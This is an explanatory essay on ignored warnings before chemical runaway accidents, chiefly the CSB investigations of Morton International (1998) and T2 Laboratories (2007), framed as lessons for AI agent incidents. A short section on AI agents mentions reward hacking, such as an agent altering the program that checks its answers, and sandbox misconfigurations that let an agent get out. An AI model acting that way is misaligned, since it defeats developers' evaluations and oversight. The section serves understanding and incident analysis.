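# Ignored Warnings Before Chemical Accidents and Their Lessons for AI Agent Incidents

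## Runaway reactions, near misses and the Chemical Safety Board

Process safety is the branch of engineering that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants handling hazardous chemicals. Much of its knowledge comes from accidents. In the United States, an independent agency called the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates serious ones and publishes its findings. Its reports often describe warnings in the months or years before an explosion, such as a batch that overheated and then returned to normal, or a laboratory memo recommending more tests. People at the plant had noticed these warnings, and had often recorded them, but did not act on them.

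In 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks largely by themselves. Some of those incidents also had earlier signals. How far the experience of chemical plants applies to them depends on the details of both, starting with the role of heat in chemical accidents.

### How a reaction runs away

Many industrial reactions give off heat, including some that need steam to get started. The operator has to remove that heat as fast as the reaction produces it, usually by running water through a jacket around the vessel, or by letting solvent boil off, condensing the vapor and returning the liquid. In a runaway reaction, the mixture produces heat faster than the vessel can lose it, so it gets hotter and reacts even faster.

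Heat production and heat removal grow in different ways as the temperature rises. The Health and Safety Executive's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a rule of thumb: the rate of a reaction, and with it the rate of heat production, doubles with every 10 °C. That is exponential growth. Heat removal through a wall grows only in proportion to the gap between the temperature of the mixture and that of the coolant. In symbols:

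heat production = P₀ × 2^((T − T₀)/10)

heat removal = U × A × (T − Tc)

T is the temperature of the mixture and Tc is the temperature of the coolant. P₀ is the heat production at a starting temperature T₀, A is the area of wall in contact with the coolant, and U measures how readily heat passes through each square meter of that wall.

In a simple example, a reactor is in balance at 60 °C with coolant at 20 °C. The reaction produces 100 units of heat in the time the coolant removes 100. The mixture then warms up while the coolant stays at 20 °C.

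| Mixture | Gap to coolant | Heat production | Heat removal | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 40 degrees | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 70 °C | 50 degrees | 200 | 125 | 75 |
| 80 °C | 60 degrees | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| 90 °C | 70 degrees | 800 | 175 | 625 |

When the mixture warms by 30 degrees, heat production doubles three times, to eight times its original rate. The temperature gap between the mixture and the coolant grows from 40 to 70 degrees, so heat removal rises to only 1.75 times its original rate. The excess heat warms the mixture further.

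A rise of one degree can start the runaway. At 61 °C, heat production is already up by about 7 percent but heat removal by only 2.5 percent, so the balance at 60 °C could not correct itself. An operator or an automatic controller had to keep adjusting the cooling. Under the doubling rule, a reactor with fixed cooling recovers from a small temperature rise only if the reactor is less than 10/ln 2, or about 14 degrees, hotter than its coolant, because removal then grows by a larger fraction per degree than production does. A designer can achieve that with a bigger cooling surface and warmer coolant.

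Real reactions depart from the rule, and all of them slow down once the ingredients run out. But by then the mixture may be hot enough for something else in the vessel to start breaking down. The runaway reactions issue of the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a series on lessons from accidents, describes a typical sequence. Cooling fails while unreacted material is still in the reactor. The temperature rises in proportion to the amount of that material, and may get high enough to start a decomposition reaction, which releases more heat. Violent boiling or a rush of gas then raises the pressure, which can burst the vessel.

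### Size and recipe

Heat production depends on the volume of the mixture, while heat removal through the wall depends on the wall's area. Doubling a vessel's volume without changing its shape increases its wall area only about 1.6 times (2 to the power of two thirds). To hold the doubled reactor at 60 °C, the operator would have to widen the temperature gap between the mixture and the coolant from 40 degrees to about 50, which makes the reactor even less able to correct itself. A 1,000-liter reactor produces a thousand times as much heat as a one-liter flask of the same shape but has only a hundred times the wall area. So a reaction that a chemist has to keep warming in the laboratory may need strong cooling in the plant, which someone who has only seen it in a flask has little reason to expect.

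Changing a recipe can do as much damage as changing a vessel. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007) describes such a case at Synthron, a maker of paint and coating additives in Morganton, North Carolina. A customer had ordered 12 percent more of an additive than a standard batch would yield. To avoid running two half-size batches, the plant superintendent scaled up the recipe and put almost all of the extra monomer (the raw material that forms polymer chains) into the first charge to the reactor. The plant was also short of one solvent, and managers made up part of the shortfall with another that boiled at a higher temperature.

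To fill an order for 12 percent more product, the plant started the reaction with 45 percent more monomer in the reactor. The combined changes raised the maximum heat output to at least 2.3 times that of the standard recipe, which was more than the condenser could remove. On January 31, 2006, solvent vapor escaped through the reactor's hatch, filled part of the building and exploded, killing one worker and injuring 14.

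The investigators got the 2.3 figure from reaction calorimetry, a laboratory method that measures the heat flowing from a small reacting sample. Synthron had not done this for its own process. An earlier plant manager had set batch sizes by trial and error, increasing them until a sight glass showed that the condenser was close to flooding or the plant neared some other limit. Nobody had written down how much heat the condenser could remove.

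### Cooling, relief and laboratory tests

The Health and Safety Executive advises companies to design the hazard out first where they can. One way is to feed in an ingredient gradually, so that the vessel never holds much unreacted material to fuel a runaway. Another is to heat the reactor with a medium that cannot get hot enough to decompose the mixture. Controls come next. They include temperature sensors, alarms, automatic trips and interlocks, which are devices that block a step until the conditions for doing it safely are met.

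Relief devices and emergency cooling are for reactions that are already out of control. A rupture disk is a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure and opens a vent. Operators may also be able to flood the reactor's jacket with cold water, inject a chemical that stops the reaction, or dump the contents into a tank of cold liquid. Engineers can size this equipment only if they know how the reaction behaves in a runaway, because a vent wide enough for the gas from a normal batch may then be far too narrow.

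That knowledge has to come from tests on small samples, since testing in a full-size reactor would be unsafe. The Health and Safety Executive says in its technical guidance that literature searches and calculations are a starting point and can't replace testing. Screening tests heat a few milligrams of material to find the temperature at which it decomposes. Adiabatic tests, which let almost no heat escape from the sample, imitate a large vessel whose cooling has failed. They measure how fast a runaway produces heat and gas and how long it takes to peak, and engineers can use the results to calculate a vent size.

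The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Synthron report described written procedures as the least reliable kind of safeguard. Synthron relied mainly on its batch sheet. The reactor had no high-pressure alarm and no automatic emergency cooling. The senior operator went back into the building in a respirator to turn on the cooling water by hand, and the building exploded less than 30 seconds after he came out.

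Two kinds of review are supposed to catch such gaps beforehand. A process hazard analysis systematically examines what can go wrong in a process and which safeguards would stop it. Management of change is a required review of a change's safety effects before anyone makes the change. Synthron had not done a formal hazard analysis. Its managers asked the plant chemist about the solvent substitution, who estimated that it would raise the boiling point by about 1 °C. All the changes together raised it by almost 5 °C, and neither the chemist nor the managers considered what the additional monomer would do.

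### Near misses, precursors and warnings

*Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood and Allford, 2025), a guide from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, classifies incidents by whether energy or hazardous material escaped and how serious the consequences were. In an accident, the release has significant consequences. In a near miss, a release also occurs, but a planned control or chance interrupts the sequence before serious consequences follow. A "potential accident" is an unsafe act or condition that someone or something stopped before any release.

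Synthron's reactor had an unsafe condition that caused no release during normal running. Operators opened the reactor hatch after every batch to clean the vessel, then closed it with only four of the 18 clamps the manufacturer specified. Investigators calculated that with four clamps the hatch would begin to leak at about 23 pounds per square inch, less than a third of the reactor's rated pressure. The hatch held during ordinary batches because they stayed below that pressure.

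The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) uses "near miss" more loosely than the handbook. *Morton International Explosion*, the CSB's digest of its first investigation of a runaway at a dye plant, applies the term to batches that exceeded their temperature range and then came back under control. This broader meaning is more useful for comparing industries. It covers any event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a working safeguard or luck, even if nothing left the vessel.

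A precursor is an earlier event or finding that shares a cause with a later accident and could have revealed that cause. Many near misses are precursors, but so are some findings that aren't near misses, such as a laboratory result that nobody passed on. Staff can recognize a near miss on the day it happens, but they can call something a precursor only after the later accident.

In 1931 the American safety writer Herbert Heinrich used a triangle to illustrate the idea that small and large events share causes, with a few major accidents at the top and many minor incidents at the base. Heinrich and others claimed a fixed ratio between the levels. Wood and Allford reject the ratio as not credible but keep the triangle as a picture of the connection. They recommend that companies register every incident, near miss and potential accident, periodically check the register for patterns, and investigate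 events that meet set criteria. One possible criterion is that the event could have done far more harm in other circumstances, so a harmless event may deserve more attention than one that caused an injury.

Before an accident at the Nippon Shokubai chemical works in Himeji, Japan, there had been both signals that nobody understood and warnings that somebody gave. According to the European Commission bulletin, acrylic acid had accidentally begun to polymerize in another unit's tank in 1994. The company responded by fitting continuous measurement to tanks that received liquid at over 80 °C, but left other tanks of the same type unchanged. Staff had also controlled earlier polymerizations by spraying water, which reassured them that it would work again.

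On September 29, 2012, a 70-cubic-meter tank of acrylic acid at the plant began to overheat, and spraying it with water did not stop the overheating. When municipal firefighters arrived, company technicians told them that the tank might explode. The firefighters still began setting up more water cannons. The tank exploded, killing one firefighter and injuring 36 other people.

Signals and warnings call for different remedies. Better testing, instruments and training help people interpret a signal. A warning already states the danger, so the remedy is to get it to someone with the authority and willingness to stop work. Hindsight also distorts signals more than warnings. A plant's records may hold dozens of temperature overruns that led to nothing, and after an explosion it is easy to pick out the ones that mattered. Such selection is less of a problem with warnings, because someone described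 the danger beforehand, although accident reports seldom count the warnings that proved wrong.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India and a series of accidents in the United States. The board opened more than seven years later, on January 5, 1998, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Celebrates 25th Anniversary* (2023). It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. According to the board's account of its history, Congress wanted its investigations to be completely independent of the two agencies that write and enforce the rules, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The board can therefore examine a chemical release that broke no rule, and it can find fault with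 the rules.

Under the statute reproduced in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority*, the President appoints the Board's five members with the Senate's consent. The Board must investigate accidental releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage, and must report the causes to the public. It must also investigate releases that could have killed or injured a number of members of the public, and it may study a hazard before any release occurs. The Board has also studied accidents as a group, as in its 2002 review of reactive incidents.

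The U.S. Chemical Safety Board deploys to only a small share of serious accidents. It has deployed roughly 180 times since 1998, or six or seven times a year, according to *About the CSB*. Companies reported 495 serious incidents to it between 2020, when a reporting rule took effect, and April 2025, or about a hundred a year.

Once on site, investigators interview witnesses, collect company records, and send samples and equipment to independent laboratories. The law allows them to enter the property, inspect files and issue subpoenas. They may also reconstruct the chemistry. After a 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2009) commissioned laboratory tests of the company's recipe, calculated the relief capacity the reactor would have needed, and estimated the force of the blast from a survey of 32 damaged structures. Staff then draft a report for the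 board's members to vote on. They seldom stop at a broken valve or an operator's mistake, because they are looking for root causes, which are usually weaknesses in how a company manages safety.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cannot fine anyone or order a change. It makes recommendations to companies, regulators, trade associations and others, and its staff track each one until the members vote to close it. According to its *Documents* page, the Board had made 1,047 recommendations by mid-2026, of which 123 were still open. When a recommendation goes to the head of the EPA or to the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes OSHA, that official may refuse it but must reply in writing within 180 days and give reasons for any refusal. The statute places no similar duty on companies.

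Congress also barred the use of the Board's conclusions, findings and recommendations in any lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. This fits Wood and Allford's principle that investigators who want to learn what happened should ideally work apart from those who want to establish who was responsible, because fear of punishment leads people to hide the truth. The protection is narrow, however, because the reports are public and a company that cooperates may still get bad press or lose customers.

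The Trump administration has tried to abolish the Board. Ludwig (2026) reported the attempt in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* on June 5, nine days after the Board issued its final report on a fatal runaway reaction in Louisville, Kentucky.

### AI agents and their records

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using tools such as a command line or a browser. It chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, often with no person approving each step. Developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, both before and after releasing it. For example, an evaluation of hacking skill may give the agent a practice network to break into. Developers usually run such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from the internet and other systems, but a mistake in its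 settings can leave a way out. An agent may also score well on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as by altering the program that checks its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers can look for such behavior in the transcript, the record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results during a run. Transcripts serve roughly the same purpose as batch sheets and temperature charts at a chemical plant, but a large set of evaluations can produce far more of them than a developer's staff could read.

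## Morton International, 1998: overheating batches treated as a quality problem

On the evening of April 8, 1998, a reactor exploded at Morton International's dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, injuring nine workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which then had five employees, took more than two years to reach its findings. Its investigators presented them at a public meeting in July 2000, transcribed in *Morton Specialty Chemical (Rohm and Haas) Incident* (2000). *Chemical Manufacturing Incident*, the CSB's full report, published a month later, attributes the explosion to a runaway reaction. Morton's own researchers had warned of such a reaction nine years earlier, and operators had since struggled to control the temperature of several batches.

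### The last batch

The plant was making Automate Yellow 96, a dye for tinting fuels, from ortho-nitrochlorobenzene and 2-ethylhexylamine. Neither ingredient is especially reactive alone, but when mixed they begin to react and give off heat at about 38 °C. At about 195 °C the finished dye starts to decompose, which produces more heat and a lot of gas. Operators were supposed to heat the mixture in stages to between 150 and 153 °C over six to eight hours.

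Chilworth Technology, a testing firm hired by the CSB, calculated that without cooling, the dye-forming reaction alone could heat the mixture from 40 °C to 213 °C, hot enough to set off the decomposition.

The reactor was a 2,000-gallon kettle built in 1962. Operators turned valves by hand to let steam or cooling water into its jacket, and had no gauge to show how much of either was flowing. The kettle had no temperature or pressure alarms and no automatic shutdown.

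Two operators ran the batch, one of whom had worked at the plant for 31 years. They skipped a step that would have brought the first ingredient to between 40 and 42 °C, and began heating at about 7:40 p.m. The temperature normally rose by one or two degrees a minute at this stage, but this time the lead operator saw the tenths digit on the display changing very fast. At about 8:05 the mixture reached 100 °C and the operators switched from steam to cooling water.

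The temperature kept climbing. Other operators came to help. They and the supervisor checked the valves and found them correctly set. The kettle began to shake, and its rupture disks burst at 180 to 190 °C. One operator saw the display jump from 190 to 260 °C in less than 30 seconds, shouted to the others and ran. At 8:18 the pressure blew the hatch off the kettle. Hot liquid and vapor shot through the roof and ignited. The blast threw the lead operator and the supervisor from an exit stairway to the ground, and both spent five days in intensive care with burns. Police told residents of about 100 city blocks to stay indoors.

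The rupture disks had opened, but the vent behind them was much too small. Its area was 28 square inches, and Morton later calculated that the decomposition had required 116. The plant had sized the vent for a different emergency, a fire outside the kettle that boiled a solvent inside it.

### The research memos

Morton's researchers in Hounslow, England, began developing the dye in 1986 and noticed that the reaction gave off heat. In 1987 Morton paid Brunel University to run a screening test, which showed that the dye decomposed above 220 °C. The Hounslow researchers controlled the heat by adding the nitrochlorobenzene in four equal portions and letting the reaction subside after each one.

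In April 1989 the researchers wrote a review of the process that recommended further tests to measure how fast the reaction would go under the worst conditions, how fast the dye would decompose and how quickly the pressure would rise, partly to size the emergency vent. They also recommended alarms and a way to add cooling water directly to the mixture in an emergency.

Hounslow faxed the review to Paterson on April 28, 1989. Morton neither ran the tests nor installed the equipment. Cost is a poor explanation for skipping the tests, because Richard Wedlich of Chilworth told the CSB meeting that a full program would cost well under $10,000. The tests would also have shown that the dye decomposed closer to its 160 °C processing limit than Brunel's result implied. Brunel's result implied a margin of 60 degrees, but the CSB's tests found 35.

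Researchers at Paterson responded to Hounslow's concerns by running more experiments, and decided that heating the mixture in stages would reduce the risk of overheating. But they also stopped adding the nitrochlorobenzene in portions, to reduce workers' exposure to the toxic chemical. The kettle now held the full amount of both ingredients before heating began, which increased the risk of overheating. Morton did not assess this added risk.

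A Morton pilot plant in Ringwood, Illinois, then made six trial batches of 80 to 425 gallons and kept them all within limits. Staff there wrote in a memo that staged heating could easily handle Hounslow's concern about heat. In June 1990, a Ringwood operator wrote of one batch, "This batch wants to run." The trials were weak evidence of safety at full scale, since small vessels are easier to cool, but the Paterson plant relied on them when it began production that September.

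The information package that Paterson used to design the process mentioned the heat of the dye-forming reaction but left out the decomposition and Hounslow's recommendations. Morton's own rules required the package to include such test results. The memos stayed in the plant's files, but the operators and supervisors did not know about them. David Heller, the lead investigator, could not establish why, because most of the people involved had retired or moved on.

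### Eight overheated batches

Operators recorded times, temperatures and comments on a batch sheet. When a batch was finished, they gave the sheet to their supervisor with the temperature chart attached. The CSB used these papers and interviews to identify eight earlier batches that had overheated:

| Batch | Date | Kettle | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1991 | 1,000 gallons | Reached 134 °C in a step meant to end at 110 °C; operators wrote "cooling not controlling temp" |
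| 5 | November 1991 | 1,000 gallons | Reached 120 °C during a hold at 108 to 110 °C; operators wrote that cooling was inadequate |
| 14 | July 1994 | 1,000 gallons | Off the chart for about 30 minutes |
| 15 | September 1994 | 1,000 gallons | Off the chart for about 30 minutes |
| 18 | September 1995 | 1,000 gallons | Off the chart for 75 minutes |
| 28 | April 1997 | 2,000 gallons | Heated much faster than expected; operators wrote "cooling water of no use" |
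| 30 | October 1997 | 2,000 gallons | Off the chart for about 30 minutes |
| 31 | March 1998 | 2,000 gallons | Off the chart for about 45 minutes; operators recalled 180 to 200 °C |

That is about a quarter of all the batches before the accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board gives the total as 32 in its digest, while the figures in its full report add up to 31.

The chart stopped at 150 °C, roughly where a normal batch finished, so a slight overrun and a very dangerous one looked much the same on it. The digital display could show higher temperatures, but the figure for batch 31 comes only from operators' memories. If they were right, that batch came within a few degrees of the decomposition temperature or passed it, eight days before the explosion.

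Accounts differ on how clearly the operators raised the problem. According to EHS Today's *CSB Report Faults Morton Safety Practices* (2000), management ignored repeated warnings from operators that the cooling was often ineffective. The full report contains more limited evidence. Operators had written complaints about the cooling on three of the batch sheets, but they did not always record high temperatures, and they did not tell supervisors about an overrun once they had regained control. One operator said he had raised the issue with his supervisor. No supervisor remembered this, though several knew that batches had run hot.

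At the public meeting, Board member Paul Hill asked whether operators had told management that the process was dangerous and might blow up. Heller knew of only one who had discussed that specific concern, in an interview. The batch sheets mostly contained signals that somebody had to interpret, and Hounslow's review, which would have helped, was in a file.

### The hazard analysis and the larger kettle

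In January 1995, an engineer, a chemist, a safety professional and an operator carried out a process hazard analysis of the plant's kettles. They asked what would happen if a runaway reaction occurred, and recorded the hazard and its consequences as "Not Applicable." They had relied on the pilot batches and on the apparent success of production at Paterson, where four batches had already overheated. They considered a failure of the heating system but not inadequate cooling. Team members later said they had not known about Hounslow's work.

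OSHA's process safety management rule did not cover Yellow 96, but Morton voluntarily included the dye in its own version of the program. That version omitted OSHA's requirement to identify previous incidents that could have been catastrophic. Including the requirement might not have been enough, because someone would still have had to recognize the overheated batches as such incidents.

In September 1996 the plant moved production from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon kettles to avoid color contamination between dyes. It also increased the batch size by about 9 percent. EHS Today reported that Morton had doubled the size and increased the speed of production, but only the kettle size had doubled. Bill Kane, a New Jersey union leader, described the larger batch and the earlier decision to add all the ingredients at once as a "speed-up." The CSB did not give production speed as the reason for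 any of these changes.

The changes left about 10 percent less cooling surface for each gallon of mixture, and operators were already having trouble controlling the temperature. The CSB counted five overheated batches among the 25 before the changes and three among the six after them. With so few batches, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. The figures therefore can't prove that the larger kettle caused more overheating, but they are consistent with the loss of cooling surface and were a good reason to investigate.

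The move required a management-of-change review under the plant's own definition, but nobody did one. Staff crossed out the old quantities on the batch sheet and wrote in the new ones, but the sheet still specified a 1,000-gallon kettle at the time of the explosion. Paterson's managers acknowledged in interviews that they should have reviewed the changes.

### A quality concern

Supervisors told the CSB that they had considered high temperatures a quality concern, not a safety issue. The batch sheet also gave only production reasons for its temperature limit: "DO NOT heat batch above 160°C or yield and quality will be lower." Nobody had trained the operators or supervisors on the risk of a runaway reaction, so they had little reason to see the limit as a safety limit.

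The quality problem may have been a sign of the danger. Gerald Poje, another Board member, suggested at the meeting that yields were poor at high temperatures because some of the product was already decomposing. Heller agreed that this was possible and said the plant "never put two and two together."

Operators regained control of all eight batches and finished them. Treating the overruns as a quality problem made it easy to stop asking questions once a batch had recovered, because the concern was whether the dye was good enough to sell. Safety investigators would have asked how hot the kettle could have become if the operator had turned on the water a few minutes later, and a batch that recovered is just as useful for answering that question.

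The same belief put people in danger on the night of the explosion. Operators had instructions to turn the cooling fully on and call a supervisor, but none on when to leave. Every earlier batch had come back under control. The supervisor and four operators stayed near the kettle as it passed 160 °C, and some were still there after the disks burst. Once they had confirmed that the steam was off and the water was on, they could do nothing more. The CSB concluded that better emergency procedures and training would probably have led them to evacuate sooner and avoid injury.

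Operators had also learned things about the reaction that nobody added to the batch sheet. The sheet said to heat the mixture to 90 °C to start the reaction. The operators of the last batch waited until at least 100 °C to begin cooling, but other operators and supervisors knew that the reaction took off before 90 °C and said that cooling should begin at 70 to 80 °C. Diane Stein, from the union local that represented Morton's workers, said the lead operator had followed the procedure exactly. That overlooks the temperature adjustment, which was skipped, as it often was. But the sheet's instruction on when to stop heating was less safe than what experienced operators did.

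### The Board's findings and the company's response

The CSB's *Morton International Inc. Runaway Chemical Reaction*, which the Board approved on August 16, 2000, named two root causes. The plant's hazard reviews had not addressed the dangers of the reaction, and the safety information given to operators and the review team had not warned them of a runaway. The Board listed the failures to investigate the overheated batches and to review the 1996 changes as contributing causes. It still thought that investigating the batches would probably have uncovered the hazard, so the plant could have found it without the lost memos.

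The Board recommended that the Paterson plant document and investigate near misses, meaning any departure from normal limits that could have led to a significant incident. Under that standard, the plant would investigate a batch that overheated and recovered, even if the dye was fine. The Board also recommended that the plant redo its hazard analyses, check its vents, assess the need for alarms and emergency shutdown equipment, and rewrite its procedures and training. It asked Morton to share safety information and operating experience across the company, and it asked OSHA and the EPA to issue joint guidelines on reactive hazards and take part in a national study of them.

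Rohm and Haas, which had bought Morton in 1999, agreed with the recommendations in principle. Phil Lewis, its director of environmental health and safety, told the CSB meeting that the plant had already implemented most of them. He said the company had stopped making Yellow 96 and was treating every reactive process at Paterson as if OSHA's rule covered it. It had tested nearly all of the plant's reactive chemistry and found the existing vents adequate. It had also found that it needed to install one interlock, but so far had found no need for a system to quench a runaway reaction. Lewis also described a new safety director trained in incident investigation and a company-wide system for sharing lessons from near misses.

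EHS Today reported that OSHA had fined Morton $7,000 and reduced the fine to $5,000 in a settlement. The manager who ran the plant at the time of the explosion still had his job in July 2000. In March 2005 the CSB closed its recommendation on sharing information within the company, judging the action taken acceptable.

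## T2 Laboratories, 2007: early near misses at a small company

On December 19, 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida. The blast killed four of the company's 12 employees, including one of its two owners. It injured 32 people, 28 of them members of the public, nearly all working at neighboring businesses. Researchers at Morton had described the danger years before the explosion there, but nobody at T2 seems to have known of the reaction that destroyed the plant. However, three of T2's first ten batches had overheated.

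### The 175th batch

T2 made methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl (MCMT), an additive that raises the octane of gasoline, in a single 2,450-gallon reactor. The accident happened in the first of three production steps, in which molten sodium reacts with an organic liquid, methylcyclopentadiene, in a solvent called diglyme. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), reconstructs the day of the accident from survivors' accounts and the usual procedure. An operator in a control room 50 feet from the reactor began heating the batch at about 11:00 a.m. He would normally have turned off the heat at 149 °C, let the reaction warm itself further, and started the cooling at 182 °C, but this time the temperature kept rising.

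At 1:23 p.m. the operator had a colleague phone the owners, who were away from the plant, to report a cooling problem. When they arrived, one owner, a chemist, went to look for the mechanic. The other, a chemical engineer, went to the control room and then the reactor. He told an employee he thought there would be a fire, motioned people away, and returned to the control room. At 1:33 the reactor burst, killing him, the operator and two workers who were leaving the area.

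The explosion was equivalent to about 1,400 pounds of TNT. A 2,000-pound piece of the reactor pushed a railroad track out of line and hit a building 400 feet away. The blast also destroyed a trucking company's office trailer, which was empty because the staff had just left early for the holidays.

### The intended reaction and the solvent reaction

The Board had a laboratory run T2's recipe in small test cells that lose very little heat. In two tests with an open cell, some of the liquid boiled away and the pressure stayed below 100 pounds per square inch (psi). In two tests with a sealed cell, the pressure passed 1,500 psi and burst the cell, which held less than two ounces of material.

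The temperature in the sealed cells rose in two stages. The reaction T2 wanted, between sodium and methylcyclopentadiene, caused the gradual early rise. Above 199 °C, a much more violent reaction began. To identify it, the laboratory left out the methylcyclopentadiene and heated only sodium and the solvent, diglyme. That mixture burst its cell too, so the sodium was reacting with the diglyme.

T2's normal process ran close to the temperature at which the solvent reaction began:

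| Temperature | What happened |
|---|---|
| 99 °C | Sodium had melted; operator started the mixer |
| 149 °C | Operator turned off the heating |
| 182 °C | Operator started the cooling |
| 193 °C | Highest temperature in T2's own laboratory work |
| 199 °C | Sodium began to react with the solvent |
| 260 °C | Temperature and pressure began to rise very fast |

The solvent reaction started only 17 degrees above the temperature at which cooling began. If the cooling failed, the intended reaction could warm the mixture that much by itself. In tests, the solvent reaction heated the mixture by up to 1,300 °C per minute and raised the pressure by more than 500 psi per second.

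*Safety Module 1* (Willey, Cutlip and Fogler, 2021), a teaching exercise based on the accident, describes how the mixture produced hydrogen faster as it heated up, until the one-inch vent could no longer hold the reactor at its normal 50 psi. The solvent reaction then produced even more hydrogen. Students simulate the accident by setting U × A, the cooling capacity of the reactor wall, to zero.

### Batches 1, 5 and 10

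T2 began in 1996 as a solvent-blending business. In 1998, a distributor of fuel additives suggested that it make MCMT. Neither owner had worked with reactive processes, and they waited two years before agreeing. The chemist then worked out a recipe from old patents and ran about 110 test batches in a one-liter glass reactor to establish the chemistry and find the best yield. He never saw extreme heating, and his reactor needed occasional warming but no cooling.

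The company went straight from the one-liter reactor to the 2,450-gallon one, more than 9,000 times as large. The laboratory reactor had not needed cooling in the first step, but the plant reactor did because it had less wall area per liter, about a twentieth as much if the two had the same shape.

The owners learned this on January 9, 2004, when Batch 1 heated up unexpectedly in the first step. The reactor already had a cooling system for the later steps, so T2 changed the procedure to use it in the first step too. The company also adjusted the recipe, then started another batch. The first-step reaction got out of control in Batch 5. Batch 10 also heated up more than expected, though less severely.

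The owners changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches. They never repeated a batch to find out what had caused the heating, so they could not tell whether a better batch was due to the latest change or to chance. They also did not go back to the laboratory to measure how much heat the reaction could produce without cooling, even though Batch 1 had produced heat that about 110 laboratory batches had not revealed. On May 24, 2004, after Batch 11, the chemical engineer announced a successful start to production in a memo to investors.

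The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories Explosion and Fire* (2009), the transcript of a public meeting in Jacksonville, gives a milder account of these batches. Robert Hall, who led the investigation, said that the three batches "didn't fully run away" and that T2 had regained control by cooling them. In the final report, however, the Board called Batch 5 a runaway. The two descriptions can both be right if the intended reaction ran away in Batch 5 but the mixture did not become hot enough to start the solvent reaction.

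As at Morton, each recovery made it easier to carry on. "They normalized that deviation," Hall said, comparing T2 with NASA, which kept launching space shuttles after seeing damage to their seals until it lost the Challenger. T2 completed 164 more batches after Batch 10, but nobody can count them as evidence of safety without knowing how hot they became. The fire destroyed the records kept at the plant, so investigators had to rely on copies stored elsewhere. Hall said, however, that high temperatures in the first step had occasionally caused poor yields throughout the plant's history.

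### A larger batch, one water supply and a high-pressure disk

On July 28, 2005, T2 increased the batch size by a third, starting with Batch 42. It kept the same reactor and cooling jacket, and the Board found no record that anyone had analyzed the change. T2 then completed 133 batches at the larger size, so the increase alone can't explain the explosion, but it did make any loss of cooling more dangerous. By December 2007, demand had grown and the plant was making three batches a week.

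Cooling water came from the city supply through one pipe and one control valve. It entered the bottom of the reactor's cooling jacket, boiled, and left as steam through an open pipe at the top. A stuck valve, a blocked pipe, a faulty temperature reading or a loss of the compressed air that operated the valves could each have stopped the cooling. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause of the runaway, but could not determine which part had failed.

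Employees said that T2 ran cooling system parts until they broke. The jacket's drain valve had failed during production at least once since 2006, another possible precursor that people could understand without knowing any chemistry. At the public meeting, George McDonald, an audience member, pointed out that Jacksonville's water is very hard and that 175 batches would have left a lot of mineral scale in the jacket. Hall had no evidence that T2 had ever removed scale, and said the explosion could have knocked off any that had built up.

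The plant had a backup water tank, but it was not permanently connected to the jacket. Operators would have had to attach hoses by hand during the runaway reaction.

The reactor's last protection was a rupture disk on a four-inch vent pipe, set to burst at 400 psi. According to employees, the chemical engineer had sized it for the hydrogen that a normal batch produced. But the Board calculated that once the solvent reaction had begun, a disk of any size set at 400 psi would probably not have saved the reactor.

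A disk of the same size set at 75 psi probably would have kept the reactor from bursting. Liquids boil at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower, so if the vent had opened early, methylcyclopentadiene and solvent would have boiled off during the intended reaction, removing heat and leaving less material to react. The disk was set at 400 psi, and the vent opened too late. The pressure reached about 5,000 psi, and the reactor burst less than ten seconds after the vent opened.

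### Ignorance and neglect

The Board found that the root cause was T2's failure to recognize the runaway hazard. *Cooling & Relief Systems Caused Fla. Plant Blast* (Word, 2009) quotes the Board's chairman, John Bresland, as saying that both owners "were unaware of the potential for a runaway accident." The engineer's behavior on the day supports this, since he expected a fire and returned to a room 50 feet from the reactor.

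The danger was also hard to look up. Investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found little published about making MCMT apart from patents, which described recipes but not hazards. Afton, the only other American producer, had made the additive since the 1950s. Hall told the Board that Afton was "fully aware of the behavior of this material," including the solvent reaction, but the investigators had found nothing public on the subject. A 1960 patent on the Board's list of patents behind T2's process did contain a hint that sodium and diglyme react just above T2's operating temperature, but someone reading it for a recipe could easily have missed it.

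Some of T2's other failures are harder to explain by ignorance. A design consultant had identified the need for a hazard and operability study, a type of process hazard analysis, but investigators found no evidence that T2 did one. Even without knowing about the solvent reaction, the owners could have seen that losing the cooling was dangerous, because Batch 5 had already got out of control. They had evidently considered a loss of cooling at some point, since earlier operating procedures included emergency instructions to open the water valve fully, along with a manual bypass. The procedures in use in December 2007 had no instructions for a loss of cooling.

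So T2's ignorance of the solvent reaction largely explains its choice of rupture disk, but is a much weaker explanation for the poor maintenance, the missing study or the decision to keep producing after Batch 5.

Money may have played a part. T2 had bought a used reactor because its funds were limited, and it depended on sales to pay for more raw materials. The Board spent about $125,000 on its tests, compared with an upper estimate of $10,000 for testing Morton's dye. But the Board was paying leading specialists to reconstruct an accident, so its spending is a poor guide to what basic tests would have cost T2. About six American laboratories offered basic tests commercially.

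### The recommendation on teaching

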